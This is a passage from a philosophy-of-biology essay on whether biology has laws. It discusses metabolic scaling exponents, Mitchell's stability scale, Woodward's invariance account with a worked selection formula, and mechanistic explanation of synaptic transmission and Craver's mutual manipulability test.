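Average exponents still come close to Kleiber's. *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, published in December 2025, analysed more than 3,700 measurements and found an exponent of about 0.768. It warns against treating this figure as a universal constant, because the average probably combines groups of animals that scale differently. It cites a 2005 survey by the biologist Douglas Glazier, in which the median exponent was 0.916 for open-water invertebrates and 0.747 for other invertebrates. At these exponents, a 10,000-fold increase in mass would multiply metabolic rate by about 4,600 in the open-water group and about 970 in the other.

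The exponent also seems to evolve. *Genome and life-history evolution link bird diversification to the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* estimates exponents from 0.65 to 0.84 in different groups of birds, with shifts near the extinction that killed the other dinosaurs. These estimates are uncertain, but Beatty would look for this kind of evidence, because it links a change in the supposed constant to a particular historical event. Even a single group may not have one exponent. *Curvature in metabolic scaling* defends a model in which the graph of log metabolic rate against log mass is curved, so the exponent changes with size.

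Some physicists think that a better theory of networks can explain this variation. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, argues that the derivation by West, Brown and Enquist breaks down under its own geometric assumptions, and proposes the exponent

β = dα/(2d + α),

where d is the number of dimensions and α describes how vessels narrow when they branch. In three dimensions, branching that preserves the total cross-section has α = 2, which gives β = 3/4. In small animals, the viscosity of the blood matters more than its pulse. This raises α, and Marchesi predicts an exponent of about 0.9 for small mammals and invertebrates. If that is correct, 3/4 is a special case of a more general relation.

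Others doubt that physical constraints are the explanation at all. Monash University's *Life is defined by biology, not physics* describes a 2022 model by the biologist Craig White and colleagues, based on how animals divide their energy between growth and reproduction as they get larger. White said that evolution is "extraordinarily adept at finding loopholes" in physical limits.

### Elgin's argument and Raerinne's reply

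The philosopher Mehmet Elgin argued in 2006 that relations like Kleiber's can be strict empirical laws if they are stated in full. Raerinne (2011), in *Generalizations and Models in Ecology*, quotes his form for such a law: given a certain physical constraint and certain further conditions, all organisms show a certain biological behaviour. For Kleiber's law, the constraint would be the physics and geometry of the supply network. The law would not apply to an organism whose network works differently, so such an organism would not refute it. Sober similarly proposed including the conditions that produced Mendel's rule in a longer statement, but Elgin's conditions are physical constraints that theorists can try to specify.

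Elgin expected the objection that such laws belong to physics. He proposed that a law is distinctive of a science if its truth depends essentially on concepts from that science and all its other concepts are mathematical. As Li points out, Kleiber's law fails this test, because its full statement mentions physical constraints and physicists could define metabolic rate and body mass in physical terms. Elgin therefore looked to the bridge laws that would connect biological concepts with physical ones, and hoped that geometry might eventually replace the physical concepts in them.

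Li doubts that these bridge laws exist, since a biological property may correspond to many different physical ones, and argues that exceptions to Kleiber's law would make the bridge laws contingent too. The second objection does not follow, because metabolic rate is energy per unit of time whether or not it scales with mass to the power 3/4. But Elgin gains little from this bridge law, which is closer to a definition than to a discovery about organisms.

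Raerinne grants for the sake of argument that Elgin's laws are biological, but denies that they are strict, partly because their constants vary. Even with b fixed at 0.75, the value of a is 4.1 for warm-blooded animals, 0.14 for cold-blooded ones and 0.018 for single-celled organisms. A warm-blooded animal therefore uses about 29 times as much energy as a cold-blooded one of the same mass. In other scaling relations, b also varies. Population density is proportional to body mass to the power −0.75 among plant-eating mammals, but roughly to the power −1 among animals in general.

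Raerinne also argues that selection can change these constants. If a lineage of deer whose antlers grow faster than their bodies kept evolving towards larger size, the antlers would eventually become a handicap, as presumably happened to the Irish elk. Selection would then favour a lower exponent, or the species would die out.

The variation in *a* is not decisive, since metals also expand at different rates and thermal expansion is still lawful. The elk is also a poor test of Elgin's proposal, because no one has shown that a physical constraint fixes antler size. Raerinne's stronger objection is that Elgin takes the explanation of the constant exponents for granted, although critics have found the available explanations speculative or defective. The later disputes over supply networks support this objection, because Elgin needs a constraint that produces the exponent, and biologists and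 physicists still disagree about what it is.

Suppose researchers find a law relating metabolic rate to body size. *Constructing a Theory for Scaling and More* (West and Brown 2005) suggests that the principles behind its model come from natural selection, while the engineer Adrian Bejan derives them from a general theory of how flow systems develop. Beatty can treat the exponent as a consequence of physics if physics is responsible, but if selection is, he can ask whether it could have produced a different network.

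Kleiber's law can be useful even if it has exceptions. Physics Today's *Life's universal scaling laws* presents such relations as descriptions of idealized average organisms and attributes deviations to local conditions and evolutionary history. Raerinne (2013), in *Explanatory, Predictive, and Heuristic Roles of Allometries and Scaling Relationships*, thinks these relations are useful mainly because they reveal patterns for biologists to explain, and that they less often explain or predict anything themselves. That seems right for metabolic rate, since the average exponent hides differences that a theory would have to explain.

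### Few options and many histories

Physical constraints make a generalization more durable when they leave organisms few options. A virus that follows Caspar and Klug's pattern can have 180 or 240 proteins in its shell, but no number in between, regardless of its ancestry. Zimmerman and colleagues analysed 180-protein shells from nine virus families. Supply networks seem to permit a much wider range of metabolic scaling exponents.

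Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, expects some outcomes to recur wherever life exists, because all life faces certain problems and some of them may have few solutions. For instance, the ratio of surface to volume limits the size of a cell on any planet. Mariscal counts a generalization as part of universal biology if its justification uses principles of evolution but no contingent facts about life on Earth. The case for symmetrical virus shells comes close to meeting this standard, since it combines selection for short genomes with geometry. Beatty could accept that such generalizations would still hold if evolution were rerun, but attribute the limits to mathematics or physics. Biology would then cover only which of the permitted options organisms happen to use.

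## Laws as a matter of degree

Beatty's replies about virus shells and metabolic rates depend on treating every generalization as either guaranteed by nature or contingent. Sandra Mitchell thinks this two-way division is a mistake. Mendel's rule differs from both the conservation of energy and the coincidence that every member of a school board is bald, but a philosopher who has only the categories "law" and "accident" must group it with one of them.

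### Three ways to ask whether biology has laws

Mitchell distinguishes three approaches to the question of whether biology has laws. The normative approach is to start from a definition of law and check whether biological generalizations meet it. Beatty, Brandon and Sober all take this approach. The paradigmatic approach is to take accepted laws of physics as examples and look for biological generalizations that resemble them. The pragmatic approach, which Mitchell favours, is to ask how scientists use laws and how well biological generalizations serve the same purposes.

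In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell (2000) objects to the normative approach because hardly anything that scientists use meets the traditional definition of a law. She blames the influence of logic, in which a statement is either necessary or not. Philosophers who modelled natural necessity on logical necessity assumed that it has no degrees either. But every empirical law could have been false, so contingency alone cannot separate laws from accidents. Lavoisier's law of the conservation of mass, published in 1789, fails in nuclear reactions, where matter turns into energy. Scientists still use it every day because it holds in almost all other circumstances.

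Carrier took the paradigmatic approach when he defended biological laws against Beatty, pointing out, for instance, that some laws of superconductivity apply only in a restricted domain. Mitchell replies that a list of examples does not show what makes them laws. Raerinne (2013), in *Stability and lawlikeness*, adds that philosophers disagree even about the examples. They dispute whether the ideal gas law is true, and whether it describes causes, merely summarizes observations, or is a definition. Anyone who compares Mendel's rule with the gas law would have to settle these disputes first.

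The pragmatic approach avoids both problems. Scientists use laws to predict, explain and intervene successfully. They can use Mendel's rule for all three wherever the right conditions hold, so Mitchell sees no reason not to call it a law.

### Stability and strength

Generalizations serve these purposes to different degrees, and Mitchell proposes several scales for comparing them. A generalization is more stable when the conditions it depends on are more lasting and widespread. Its strength is how firmly one thing determines another, from a low probability to certainty. She also considers simplicity, ease of use, and abstraction, which is how much detail a generalization leaves out. Someone studying the tides can ignore that some water molecules contain heavy hydrogen, but a chemist measuring reaction speed may not be able to.

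Fourier's law and a local accident illustrate the two main scales. Fourier's law states that heat flows through a material at a rate proportional to how steeply the temperature changes. The accident, a standard example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that all the coins in his pocket on a certain day were copper.

| Generalization | What it depends on | Stability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
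| Fourier's law | Temperature differences in the universe | Very high | Fixes a definite rate of flow |
| Mendel's segregation | Genes and selection pressures that favour an even split | Intermediate | Gives each allele a probability of ½ |
| Goodman's coins | What he happened to put in his pocket | Very low | No exceptions while it lasts |

Mitchell's own ranking runs from the conservation of mass-energy at the top to Goodman's coins at the bottom. The gold spheres come just below Galileo's law of free fall and above one of Mendel's laws. She ranks them well above the coins because gold is scarce as a result of how stars formed the elements, whereas someone could easily have put a silver coin in Goodman's pocket.

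Galileo's law is a better example of her point than Fourier's law, because the acceleration it gives would be wrong if the Earth had a different mass. If the whole universe reached the same temperature, Fourier's law would have nothing left to explain, but it would still be true, because it would correctly predict no flow of heat.

The more stable a generalization is, the less a scientist has to check before using it to make a prediction. A physicist can apply the conservation of energy almost anywhere without asking about local conditions. A breeder who applies Mendel's rule to an unfamiliar species needs evidence that the gene in question segregates evenly in that species. Even so, Mendel's rule is far more reliable than the generalization about the coins, and classing it as an accident would hide that difference.

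But a pattern can last a long time or have no exceptions without being causal. Every coin in Goodman's pocket was copper, yet being in the pocket did not make any of them copper.

### Invariance

The philosopher James Woodward also rejects the choice between law and accident, and he starts from this problem. In *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001), he argues that a generalization can explain only if it is invariant, which means that it would continue to hold under some interventions on its variables. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in such a way that any change in Y comes only through the change in X. So X helps to explain Y if a generalization correctly describes how Y would change under at least some interventions on X.

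A barometer shows why the definition has to be so careful. Its reading drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention on the reading, and no storm follows, so the reading predicts the storm but does not explain it. A fall in air pressure also moves the needle, but it is not an intervention on the reading with respect to the storm, because it affects the storm independently of the reading.

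The same test separates Mendel's rule from Hempel's bald school board. Appointing a man with a full head of hair to the board does not make him bald. In a pea plant with one purple and one white allele, half the gametes carry the purple allele. But if a breeder could replace the white allele with a second purple one, all the gametes would carry a purple allele, and a cross with a white-flowered plant would no longer give any white-flowered seedlings. Mendel's rule explains the colours of the seedlings because it shows how they depend on the parents' alleles.

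Woodward's test is also more exact than the traditional requirement that laws support counterfactuals. If an urn contains only red balls, a ball drawn from it would be red, which is a counterfactual of a sort. But putting a white ball into the urn would not turn the ball red. An explanation needs counterfactuals about what would happen to the same object if someone changed it.

### An example that holds over a limited range

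Woodward's main example uses Mendel's rule to calculate how fast selection removes a harmful allele. Let *a* be a recessive allele with frequency q, let A be the alternative with frequency p = 1 − q, and suppose that the population mates at random. Organisms with two copies of *a* leave fewer offspring than the others by a fraction w. Before selection, the three types appear in the Hardy–Weinberg proportions p², 2pq and q². Selection removes a fraction w of the last group, leaving 1 − wq² of the original total. Heterozygotes pass on *a* half the time, so its new frequency is

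q′ = [pq + q²(1 − w)] / (1 − wq²),

and the change in one generation is

Δq = q′ − q = −wpq² / (1 − wq²).

With q = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the frequency of *a* falls by about 0.026. If a harsher environment raised w to 0.4, the frequency would fall by about 0.056. If *a* were rarer, with q = 0.1 and w still 0.2, its frequency would fall by only about 0.002, because few organisms would carry two copies. We can therefore use the formula to calculate what would have happened under a range of different fitnesses or frequencies.

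It can do so because changing w or q does not by itself alter how organisms make gametes. Meiotic drive does. Suppose that heterozygotes passed on *a* in 90% of their gametes, with q = 0.5 and w = 0.2 as before. Then

q′ = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 0.95 ≈ 0.68.

The formula predicts that the harmful allele's frequency will fall from 0.50 to about 0.47, but the allele would actually become much more common. So the formula is invariant under many changes in fitness and frequency, but not under changes in segregation.

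Woodward thinks this limited range is enough. To explain why *a* became rarer in one population, a biologist needs to know what would have happened in that population under other fitnesses or frequencies. Biased segregation elsewhere doesn't matter, nor does the possibility that evolution could one day bias it here. He compares the rule to Hooke's law, under which a spring's force is proportional to its stretch. The law still explains the pull of a moderately stretched spring, even though the spring would break if stretched too far.

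### Whether stability is enough

Woodward and Mitchell disagree about which property lets a generalization explain. Woodward's main counterexample is that the faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. This generalization is extremely stable, but heating one region would not heat the others, so the temperature of one region does not explain that of another. Conditions in the early universe explain both temperatures.

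A generalization can also hold under many changes while applying to few systems. A spring of unusual design might exist in only one workshop, yet Hooke's law could hold for it under a wide range of stretches. Similarly, a generalization about how a neural circuit responds to stimulation can be explanatory even if only one species has that circuit. Whether many species share a mechanism is a separate question from whether a generalization correctly describes how that mechanism responds to changes.

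Mitchell's ranking includes the generalizations about the coins and the gold spheres, which do not describe causal relations. This counts against the reply that she meant her scale only for causal relations, although she does speak of the conditions on which a causal relation depends. Her ranking also implies that the generalization about the coins is slightly lawlike, whereas Woodward says it explains nothing. He proposes a threshold, below which a generalization does not explain, and a continuum above it. This seems right, and Mitchell's account needs a threshold of this kind.

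Stability still matters, because biologists often want to apply a result beyond the population that produced it. Raerinne therefore gives three properties different roles. Invariance lets a generalization explain, stability makes it reliable when background conditions change, and scope, the range of systems it actually applies to, helps it unify knowledge. He thinks many scaling relations are stable without being explanatory. For example, the link between body size and maximum population density in plant-eating mammals holds in many conditions, but he attributes it to a common cause of both.

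Raerinne also points out that "stability" can mean several things. In one experiment, ecologists removed the animals from small islands and watched new ones arrive. The number of species returned to an equilibrium that depended on the island's size and its distance from the source of colonists. The mix of species did not stabilize in the same way, at least in the first years. A generalization about the islands could therefore be stable in one respect and unstable in another, so a single scale of stability may hide differences that matter for prediction.

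Woodward's later *Causation in Biology* (2009) also counts stability among the features that matter in biology. Stability here means whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. This is close to Mitchell's idea, except that it applies only to causal relationships.

### Necessity within limits

Brandon reaches a similar view of explanation while keeping the strict meaning of "law". He argues that biological regularities have natural necessity and explanatory power within limits, but that biologists cannot extend them to new cases as freely as physicists extend laws. John Stuart Mill noticed this contrast in 1843. He wrote that a chemist may generalize from one sample of a new substance, but that a grey crow might still exist in some unexplored region, however many black crows people have seen.

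Brandon imagines biologists who study a plant population for three years and find that its environment varies in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction. If there is good reason to think these conditions have lasted for a hundred generations, they help explain why most of the plants' seeds are sexual. They also support the claim that selection would have acted against a plant that produced all its seeds asexually. But they give little reason to expect the same pattern in another population. The genetic code applies much more widely, since it helps explain how almost all life on Earth makes proteins. Even so, he thinks it would be foolhardy to expect the same code in life on Mars, unless that life shared an origin with ours.

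Woodward's account gives "limited necessity" a clear sense. A regularity has necessity within the range of changes under which it would still hold.

Reutlinger (2014), in *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology*, argues that a generalization with such limits can still be universal in some senses. He distinguishes four. A law may hold at all places and times, cover all kinds of objects, hold under all external conditions, or hold for all values of its variables. He argues that biological generalizations can be universal in the first two senses. Bergmann's rule, for example, can begin "for anything whatever, if it belongs to a species of warm-blooded vertebrates and lives in a cooler climate". The rule does not apply to anything on Mars, where there are no such animals, but it is not false there.

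He contrasts this with an imaginary garden invented by the philosopher Michael Tooley, where all the fruit are apples and an orange turns into an elephant when it crosses the boundary. In an otherwise identical garden elsewhere, none of this happens. A law of Tooley's garden would be truly local, and nobody thinks Bergmann's rule is local in that way.

Reutlinger is right that a rule can be universal in form even if it applies only to some things. But this does little to answer Beatty, because the generalization about Goodman's coins can take the same form. It also doesn't answer Smart, who would say that "vertebrate" still refers to a branch of Earth's evolutionary tree. Reutlinger concedes that biological generalizations are not universal in the third sense, since they depend on conditions that could have been different, and he takes this to be Beatty's real point. He replies that physicists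 explain things with the second law of thermodynamics (the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease), even though it also seems to depend on a special starting condition, the very low entropy of the early universe.

### Whether this only changes the meaning of "law"

Beatty could object that Mitchell has merely lowered the standard for being a law, without finding any laws in biology. This is a fair objection to her use of the word. Woodward and Reutlinger treat the choice of word as a verbal matter, and Brandon says that scientists and philosophers may use it as they like, though Woodward later adopted a broader definition. *Laws* (Woodward 2018) defends the view that laws are generalizations that remain invariant under various sorts of changes.

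Brandon nevertheless worries that using "law" more loosely would obscure why physicists and biologists work differently. Physicists who have measured Planck's constant accurately do not need to measure it again in another place. Biologists have to keep measuring mutation rates and the strength of selection, because these differ between populations and environments. For the same reason, they often accept the expense and uncertainty of field experiments, since laboratories can easily create conditions that never occur in nature. Brandon's explanation is that physics searches for fundamental laws while much of biology investigates contingent regularities. But Mitchell can explain the contrast equally well by saying that the conditions behind Planck's constant are far more stable. Her scale has the advantage of also accounting for differences in stability within biology, such as that between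 the genetic code and the plants in one field.

Marc Lange raises a deeper objection in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*. He argues that although an accident may survive many changes, the invariance of a law differs in kind, so laws form a separate class. As Raerinne explains it, the laws of a science form a set that would remain true under every supposition consistent with the set. Ecology could then have its own laws, even though they would have failed if a meteorite had destroyed all life, because that case lies outside the concerns of ecology.

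Raerinne doubts that ecological generalizations are connected closely enough to form such a set. He also notes that Lange allows laws to have exceptions, and a set of rules with exceptions cannot firmly exclude cases in which one of the rules would fail. These are serious problems for Lange's view of biology, although the fundamental laws of physics might still differ in kind from everything else.

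The main gain concerns explanation, and it does not depend on whether we call such rules laws. On the covering-law model, Beatty's thesis implies that Mendel's rule explains nothing. Woodward points out that Beatty does not explore this consequence. Beatty can avoid it by rejecting the model, which is not part of his thesis. He already grants that contingency comes in degrees, and he can also agree that a rule that evolution produced, and could undo, correctly describes what would happen if someone changed a plant's alleles today.

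He could still say that such explanations leave something out, and Woodward would agree. Woodward calls the explanation by Hooke's law shallow because the law holds under only a narrow range of interventions, and he thinks a deeper explanation would also cover cases where the law fails. Mendel's rule has the same limitation. It explains why half of the gardener's seedlings are white, but not why a cell divides its alleles evenly or what happens differently when it does not.

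## Explanation by mechanisms

To explain why a cell divides its alleles evenly, a biologist would describe how the cell makes gametes. The two copies of a gene sit on paired chromosomes, and the cell pulls each pair apart so that a gamete receives only one copy. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) based a theory of explanation on such descriptions. Scientists often talk about mechanisms. A search for the word in titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997 gave 597 hits. But Machamer, Darden and Craver thought nobody had adequately explained what a mechanism is.

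### The definition of 2000

"Thinking about Mechanisms" (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it.

Entities are things, such as molecules and cells, and activities are what they do. Biologists usually name activities with verbs such as "bind", "open" and "diffuse". Some philosophers prefer to mention only things and their properties, and to treat an activity as a capacity that a thing has. Machamer and colleagues reply that we can know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only if we know that it relieves them. Other philosophers take processes to be fundamental and try to reduce things to them. But in molecular biology and neurobiology, every known activity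 is the activity of some entity. A mechanism therefore needs both entities and activities, so parts that do nothing, such as those of a stopped clock, are not a mechanism.

A mechanism's organization includes where its parts are, how they fit together, and the order, speed and duration of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contrasts organization with mere aggregation. Rearranging the grains in a heap of sand doesn't change the heap's weight, but two neurons can exchange chemical signals only if they are close together.

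The word "produce" excludes mere sequences and correlations. Tuesday precedes Wednesday, and a falling barometer precedes a storm, but neither produces what follows it.

The requirement of regularity is more disputed. Machamer and colleagues say that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. If this means that it must have worked many times, a one-off chain of events, such as the one that led to the First World War, cannot be a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a weaker reading, that the mechanism would probably give the same result if the same conditions recurred. Even on this reading, natural selection may not count as a mechanism if Gould was right that a replay of life would end differently. The philosophers Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein criticized the definition on this ground in 2005.

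Biologists have some freedom in choosing a mechanism's starting and finishing conditions. The start is usually a moment chosen from processes already under way, and the finish is a state that interests them, such as a completed protein or a return to rest. A mechanism is therefore always a mechanism for something, such as a worm's backing away from a touch, rather than for the worm as such.

### From one neuron to the next

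The paper's main example is chemical transmission, by which one neuron passes a signal to another. A narrow gap, the synaptic cleft, separates the two neurons. The fluid inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the fluid outside, where positively charged sodium and calcium ions are more concentrated. At the end of the sending neuron, small membrane bubbles called vesicles hold molecules of a neurotransmitter, the chemical that will carry the signal. According to *Synaptopathy*, a vesicle must first attach to the cell membrane and begin assembling the proteins that will fuse the two.

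These are the starting conditions. An electrical signal then arrives along the sending neuron. Two reviews, *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* and *Cell-Type-Specific Neuroproteomics of Synapses*, give details of the proteins involved, and with these included the steps are:

| Entity | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium channels in the sending neuron | Open and let sodium ions in | The inside of the neuron's end becomes positive, peaking at about 50 millivolts |
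| Calcium channels nearby | Open because the voltage has changed, and let calcium ions in | Calcium builds up near the vesicles |
| Synaptotagmin, a protein on the vesicle | Binds the calcium | Fusion begins |
| SNARE proteins on the vesicle and the cell membrane | Wind together and pull the two membranes into contact | The vesicle fuses with the membrane and releases its neurotransmitter |
| Neurotransmitter molecules | Diffuse across the cleft and bind to receptors | The receptors change shape |
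| Receptors, most of which are ion channels | Open and let ions through | The voltage of the receiving neuron changes |

In the case that Machamer and colleagues describe, the finishing condition is that the receiving neuron depolarizes, meaning its inside becomes less negative. The step from calcium to fusion takes less than a millisecond.

Each step has its own mechanism. The paper gives the most detail on the sodium channel, a protein that spans the membrane. One section of the protein is a spiral with evenly spaced positive charges. As the electrical signal spreads, positive charge builds up inside the neuron and repels the charges on the spiral. The spiral turns and opens a pore. The protein then bends, which moves hairpin-shaped loops into the pore, and the charges on these loops let sodium through more readily than other ions. Sodium flows in by diffusion and electrical attraction.

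### Productive continuity and missing steps

Machamer and colleagues say a description has productive continuity if it shows, without gaps, how each stage produces the next. When a biologist writes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. "Depolarization → sodium enters" explains little until someone replaces the arrow with the activities of repelling, turning and opening that connect the two. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there.

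The explanation of chemical transmission still has a gap. *The Core Complex of the Ca2+-Triggered Presynaptic Fusion Machinery* reports that researchers do not yet know how calcium triggers fusion, and that the main question is how synaptotagmin interacts with the SNARE proteins. Researchers are also unsure how many calcium ions fusion requires. *Nano-organization of synaptic calcium signaling* describes one estimate of 12 ions. Release needs at least three SNARE complexes, each complex can hold two synaptotagmin molecules, and each of these molecules must bind two calcium ions (3 × 2 × 2 = 12).

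Neuroscientists can still explain release despite this gap. They know that letting calcium in causes release and that keeping it out prevents release. On Woodward's account, this relation already explains why the vesicles released their contents, because it holds under interventions on calcium. But neuroscientists cannot yet work out what would happen if someone altered the missing step itself, for example by changing the part of synaptotagmin that acts on the SNARE proteins. An explanation with a missing step is therefore shallower, but it can still be useful.

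Knowing all the entities and activities would not be enough to calculate how fast the mechanism works. *A theory of synaptic transmission* notes that experiments had revealed the molecules involved in release, but no theory both matched the observed behaviour and described the molecules realistically. Machamer and colleagues' account allows for this because it counts rates and durations as part of a mechanism's organization. By that standard, the table above is far from complete.

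### Schemas and sketches

Biologists rarely want to describe a single synapse in a single animal. They want a description that fits many cases, which Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism schema. A schema leaves out detail that a biologist can fill in when needed. The best-known example is

DNA → RNA → protein.

A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and then uses the RNA to put amino acids in the right order to make a protein. A biologist who knows the DNA sequence can use the schema to predict the order of the amino acids.

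This schema applies to most protein synthesis in most species. In some viruses the schema is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. All three schemas contain about the same amount of detail, so they are equally abstract, but the first has a much wider scope. Beatty would count the viruses as exceptions to a supposed law, while for Machamer and colleagues they just need their own schemas, and the discovery of retroviruses does not weaken the explanation of how a pea plant makes its proteins.

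A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the proteins formed, but it included no activity that could put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it and then bonded to its neighbours.

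Watson's proposal filled the gap but was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the structures where proteins form. Biologists found that this RNA was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for the differences in their proteins. The solution required new entities and a different activity. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence to the ribosome, and transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. Weak hydrogen bonds between the bases of the two kinds of RNA put the amino acids in order.

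Machamer and colleagues think that the holes Watson proposed made protein synthesis intelligible even though they do not exist, because they showed how a cell might order amino acids. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have called this an explanation, since they required true premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mechanists distinguished accounts of how something could work from accounts of how it actually works. On that view, Watson offered only an apparent explanation. This seems the better description, because a proposal can be clear and plausible without explaining anything that happens in a cell.

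### Levels and bottoming out

The turning of the spiral in the sodium channel is part of the channel's opening, which is part of depolarization, which is part of chemical transmission, which is part of most of what a brain does. Mechanists call these levels. Something is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of that mechanism's working parts. Levels exist only within a particular mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether a sodium channel in a squid is at a higher or lower level than a valve in a human heart. Parts of very different sizes can work together at the same level.

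Machamer and colleagues think that a full explanation must include more than the lowest level. Someone who knew every movement of a sodium channel, but not that it helps neurons send signals, would not fully understand what the channel does.

Explanations nevertheless have to stop somewhere. Machamer and colleagues say that a field "bottoms out" in the entities and activities that its researchers accept as unproblematic. A neuroscientist who studies behaviour may stop at cells, while one who studies channels goes on to molecules and ions. Few of either would go on to the quantum theory of chemical bonds unless an unexpected result forced them to. In molecular biology and the molecular part of neurobiology, the paper finds four kinds of activity at the bottom:

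- Geometrical and mechanical activities, such as the turning of the spiral.
- Electrochemical activities, such as attracting, repelling and bonding.
- Energetic activities, such as diffusion.
- Electromagnetic activities, such as the conduction of impulses along nerves.

The list of activities used in mechanical explanations has grown over time. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers seeking such explanations relied mostly on shapes, pushes and collisions. Chemists and physicists later added other activities, and Machamer and colleagues expect more to follow. They accept that what counts as intelligible therefore depends on the field and the period. This is a reasonable description of how scientists work, but it does not show that the lowest-level activities need no further explanation. Chemists can still ask why hydrogen bonds form, even if molecular biologists don't need to.

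### Two other definitions

The philosopher Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism in 1996 as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". In 2002 he replaced the laws with invariant generalizations about how a change in one part changes another, which is close to Woodward's account. He also wanted parts to be robust enough that, in principle, someone could remove one and study it elsewhere, a condition that fits the parts of a clock better than some of the short-lived molecules in a cell.

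William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism in 2005 as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. The reference to function suits hearts and synapses, but climate scientists also describe a mechanism for the greenhouse effect, which serves no purpose. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it.

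Many mechanists now prefer a minimal definition that drops both function and regularity. It requires only entities whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. Critics object that almost anything then counts as a mechanism. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that do not count, including correlations, mathematical proofs, fundamental laws and the periodic table. The list is fair, but most of the things on it are obviously not mechanisms, and the 2000 definition gives biologists more to look for.

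### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

Only some of an animal's parts contribute to any one thing it does, and none of these definitions gives biologists a way to identify which. Craver proposed a test in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for an animal's behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does.

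Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To find out whether a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, a researcher could do three experiments:

1. Disable ALML, touch the head and see whether the worm fails to back up.
2. Stimulate ALML with an electric current, without touching the head, and see whether the worm backs up anyway.
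3. Touch the head, and record whether ALML fires as the worm backs up.

Craver needed both directions of the test to exclude things that merely accompany a behaviour or make it possible. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall two of his examples. Brain scanners detect an increase in blood flow when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase would not prevent them from performing the task, so Craver ruled it out as a component. Stopping someone's heart, by contrast, would prevent them from completing a word from its first few letters, yet Craver treated the heartbeat as a background condition of this task, not as part of its mechanism.

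The main objection is that nobody can change the whole in the way the test requires. Craver took over Woodward's idea of an intervention, which may affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. But a worm's backing up consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so changing it already involves changing some of those parts. The test also seems to imply that wholes and their parts cause each other. David Lewis pointed out that this would be strange, since speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak the first half of it. Craver himself agreed that causes must be distinct from their effects. He and Bechtel had argued that causes operate only within a level, and that talk of causation between levels mixes causal relations with part-whole relations.

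Craver and colleagues answer by treating the behaviour as a process with a beginning and an end. In the third experiment, the researcher touches the head, where the process starts, and looks for a response in the neuron. She doesn't intervene on the backing up as a whole. In the other two, she changes the neuron and looks at how the process ends. On this view, each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim, and together they are meant to show that the touch causes the neuron to fire and the firing causes the movement.

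They also require the neuron to do the same sort of thing in all the experiments. Brushing the head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make ALML fire so much that it dies. It doesn't follow that brushing the head kills the neuron, because brushing never produces firing that extreme.

A part can fail the revised test and still belong to the mechanism. Removing one kidney may make no difference to the concentration of the blood, because the other kidney compensates. ALMR, the partner of ALML on the other side of the worm, could likewise compensate if ALML were removed. Stimulating the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle cannot make the bicycle move, although pedalling would not move it without the bracket.

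Baumgartner and Casini think the revision gives up too much. Craver wanted to distinguish parts from non-parts, but a test that can only confirm that something is a part cannot exclude anything, not even the blood flow. They also argue that the test can wrongly identify something as a part. Suppose a candidate part responds to the start of a process only under some background conditions, and affects the end only under others. Each experiment could succeed under suitable conditions, although the candidate never carries influence from start to finish. A researcher can avoid this mistake by keeping the background conditions fixed and blocking the other routes by which the start could affect the end.

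Their remaining complaint is that belonging to a mechanism has become just another causal relation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on the electrical signals of neurons, but does not treat this as undermining explanation by mechanisms. That seems right. The objection defeats the idea that a special kind of experiment reveals a special relation between wholes and parts, but biologists can still disable, stimulate and record from a neuron to help decide whether it contributes to a behaviour.

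### How this differs from deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer example shows how explanation by mechanisms differs from their covering-law model. On that model, we explain the brief drop in a thermometer's mercury when it is heated by deducing the drop from laws about heat and expansion. A mechanist would instead describe how the heat reaches the glass before the mercury. Both explanations mention the same facts, but on the covering-law model those facts explain the drop because they imply it, while for a mechanist they explain it because they show how it came about.

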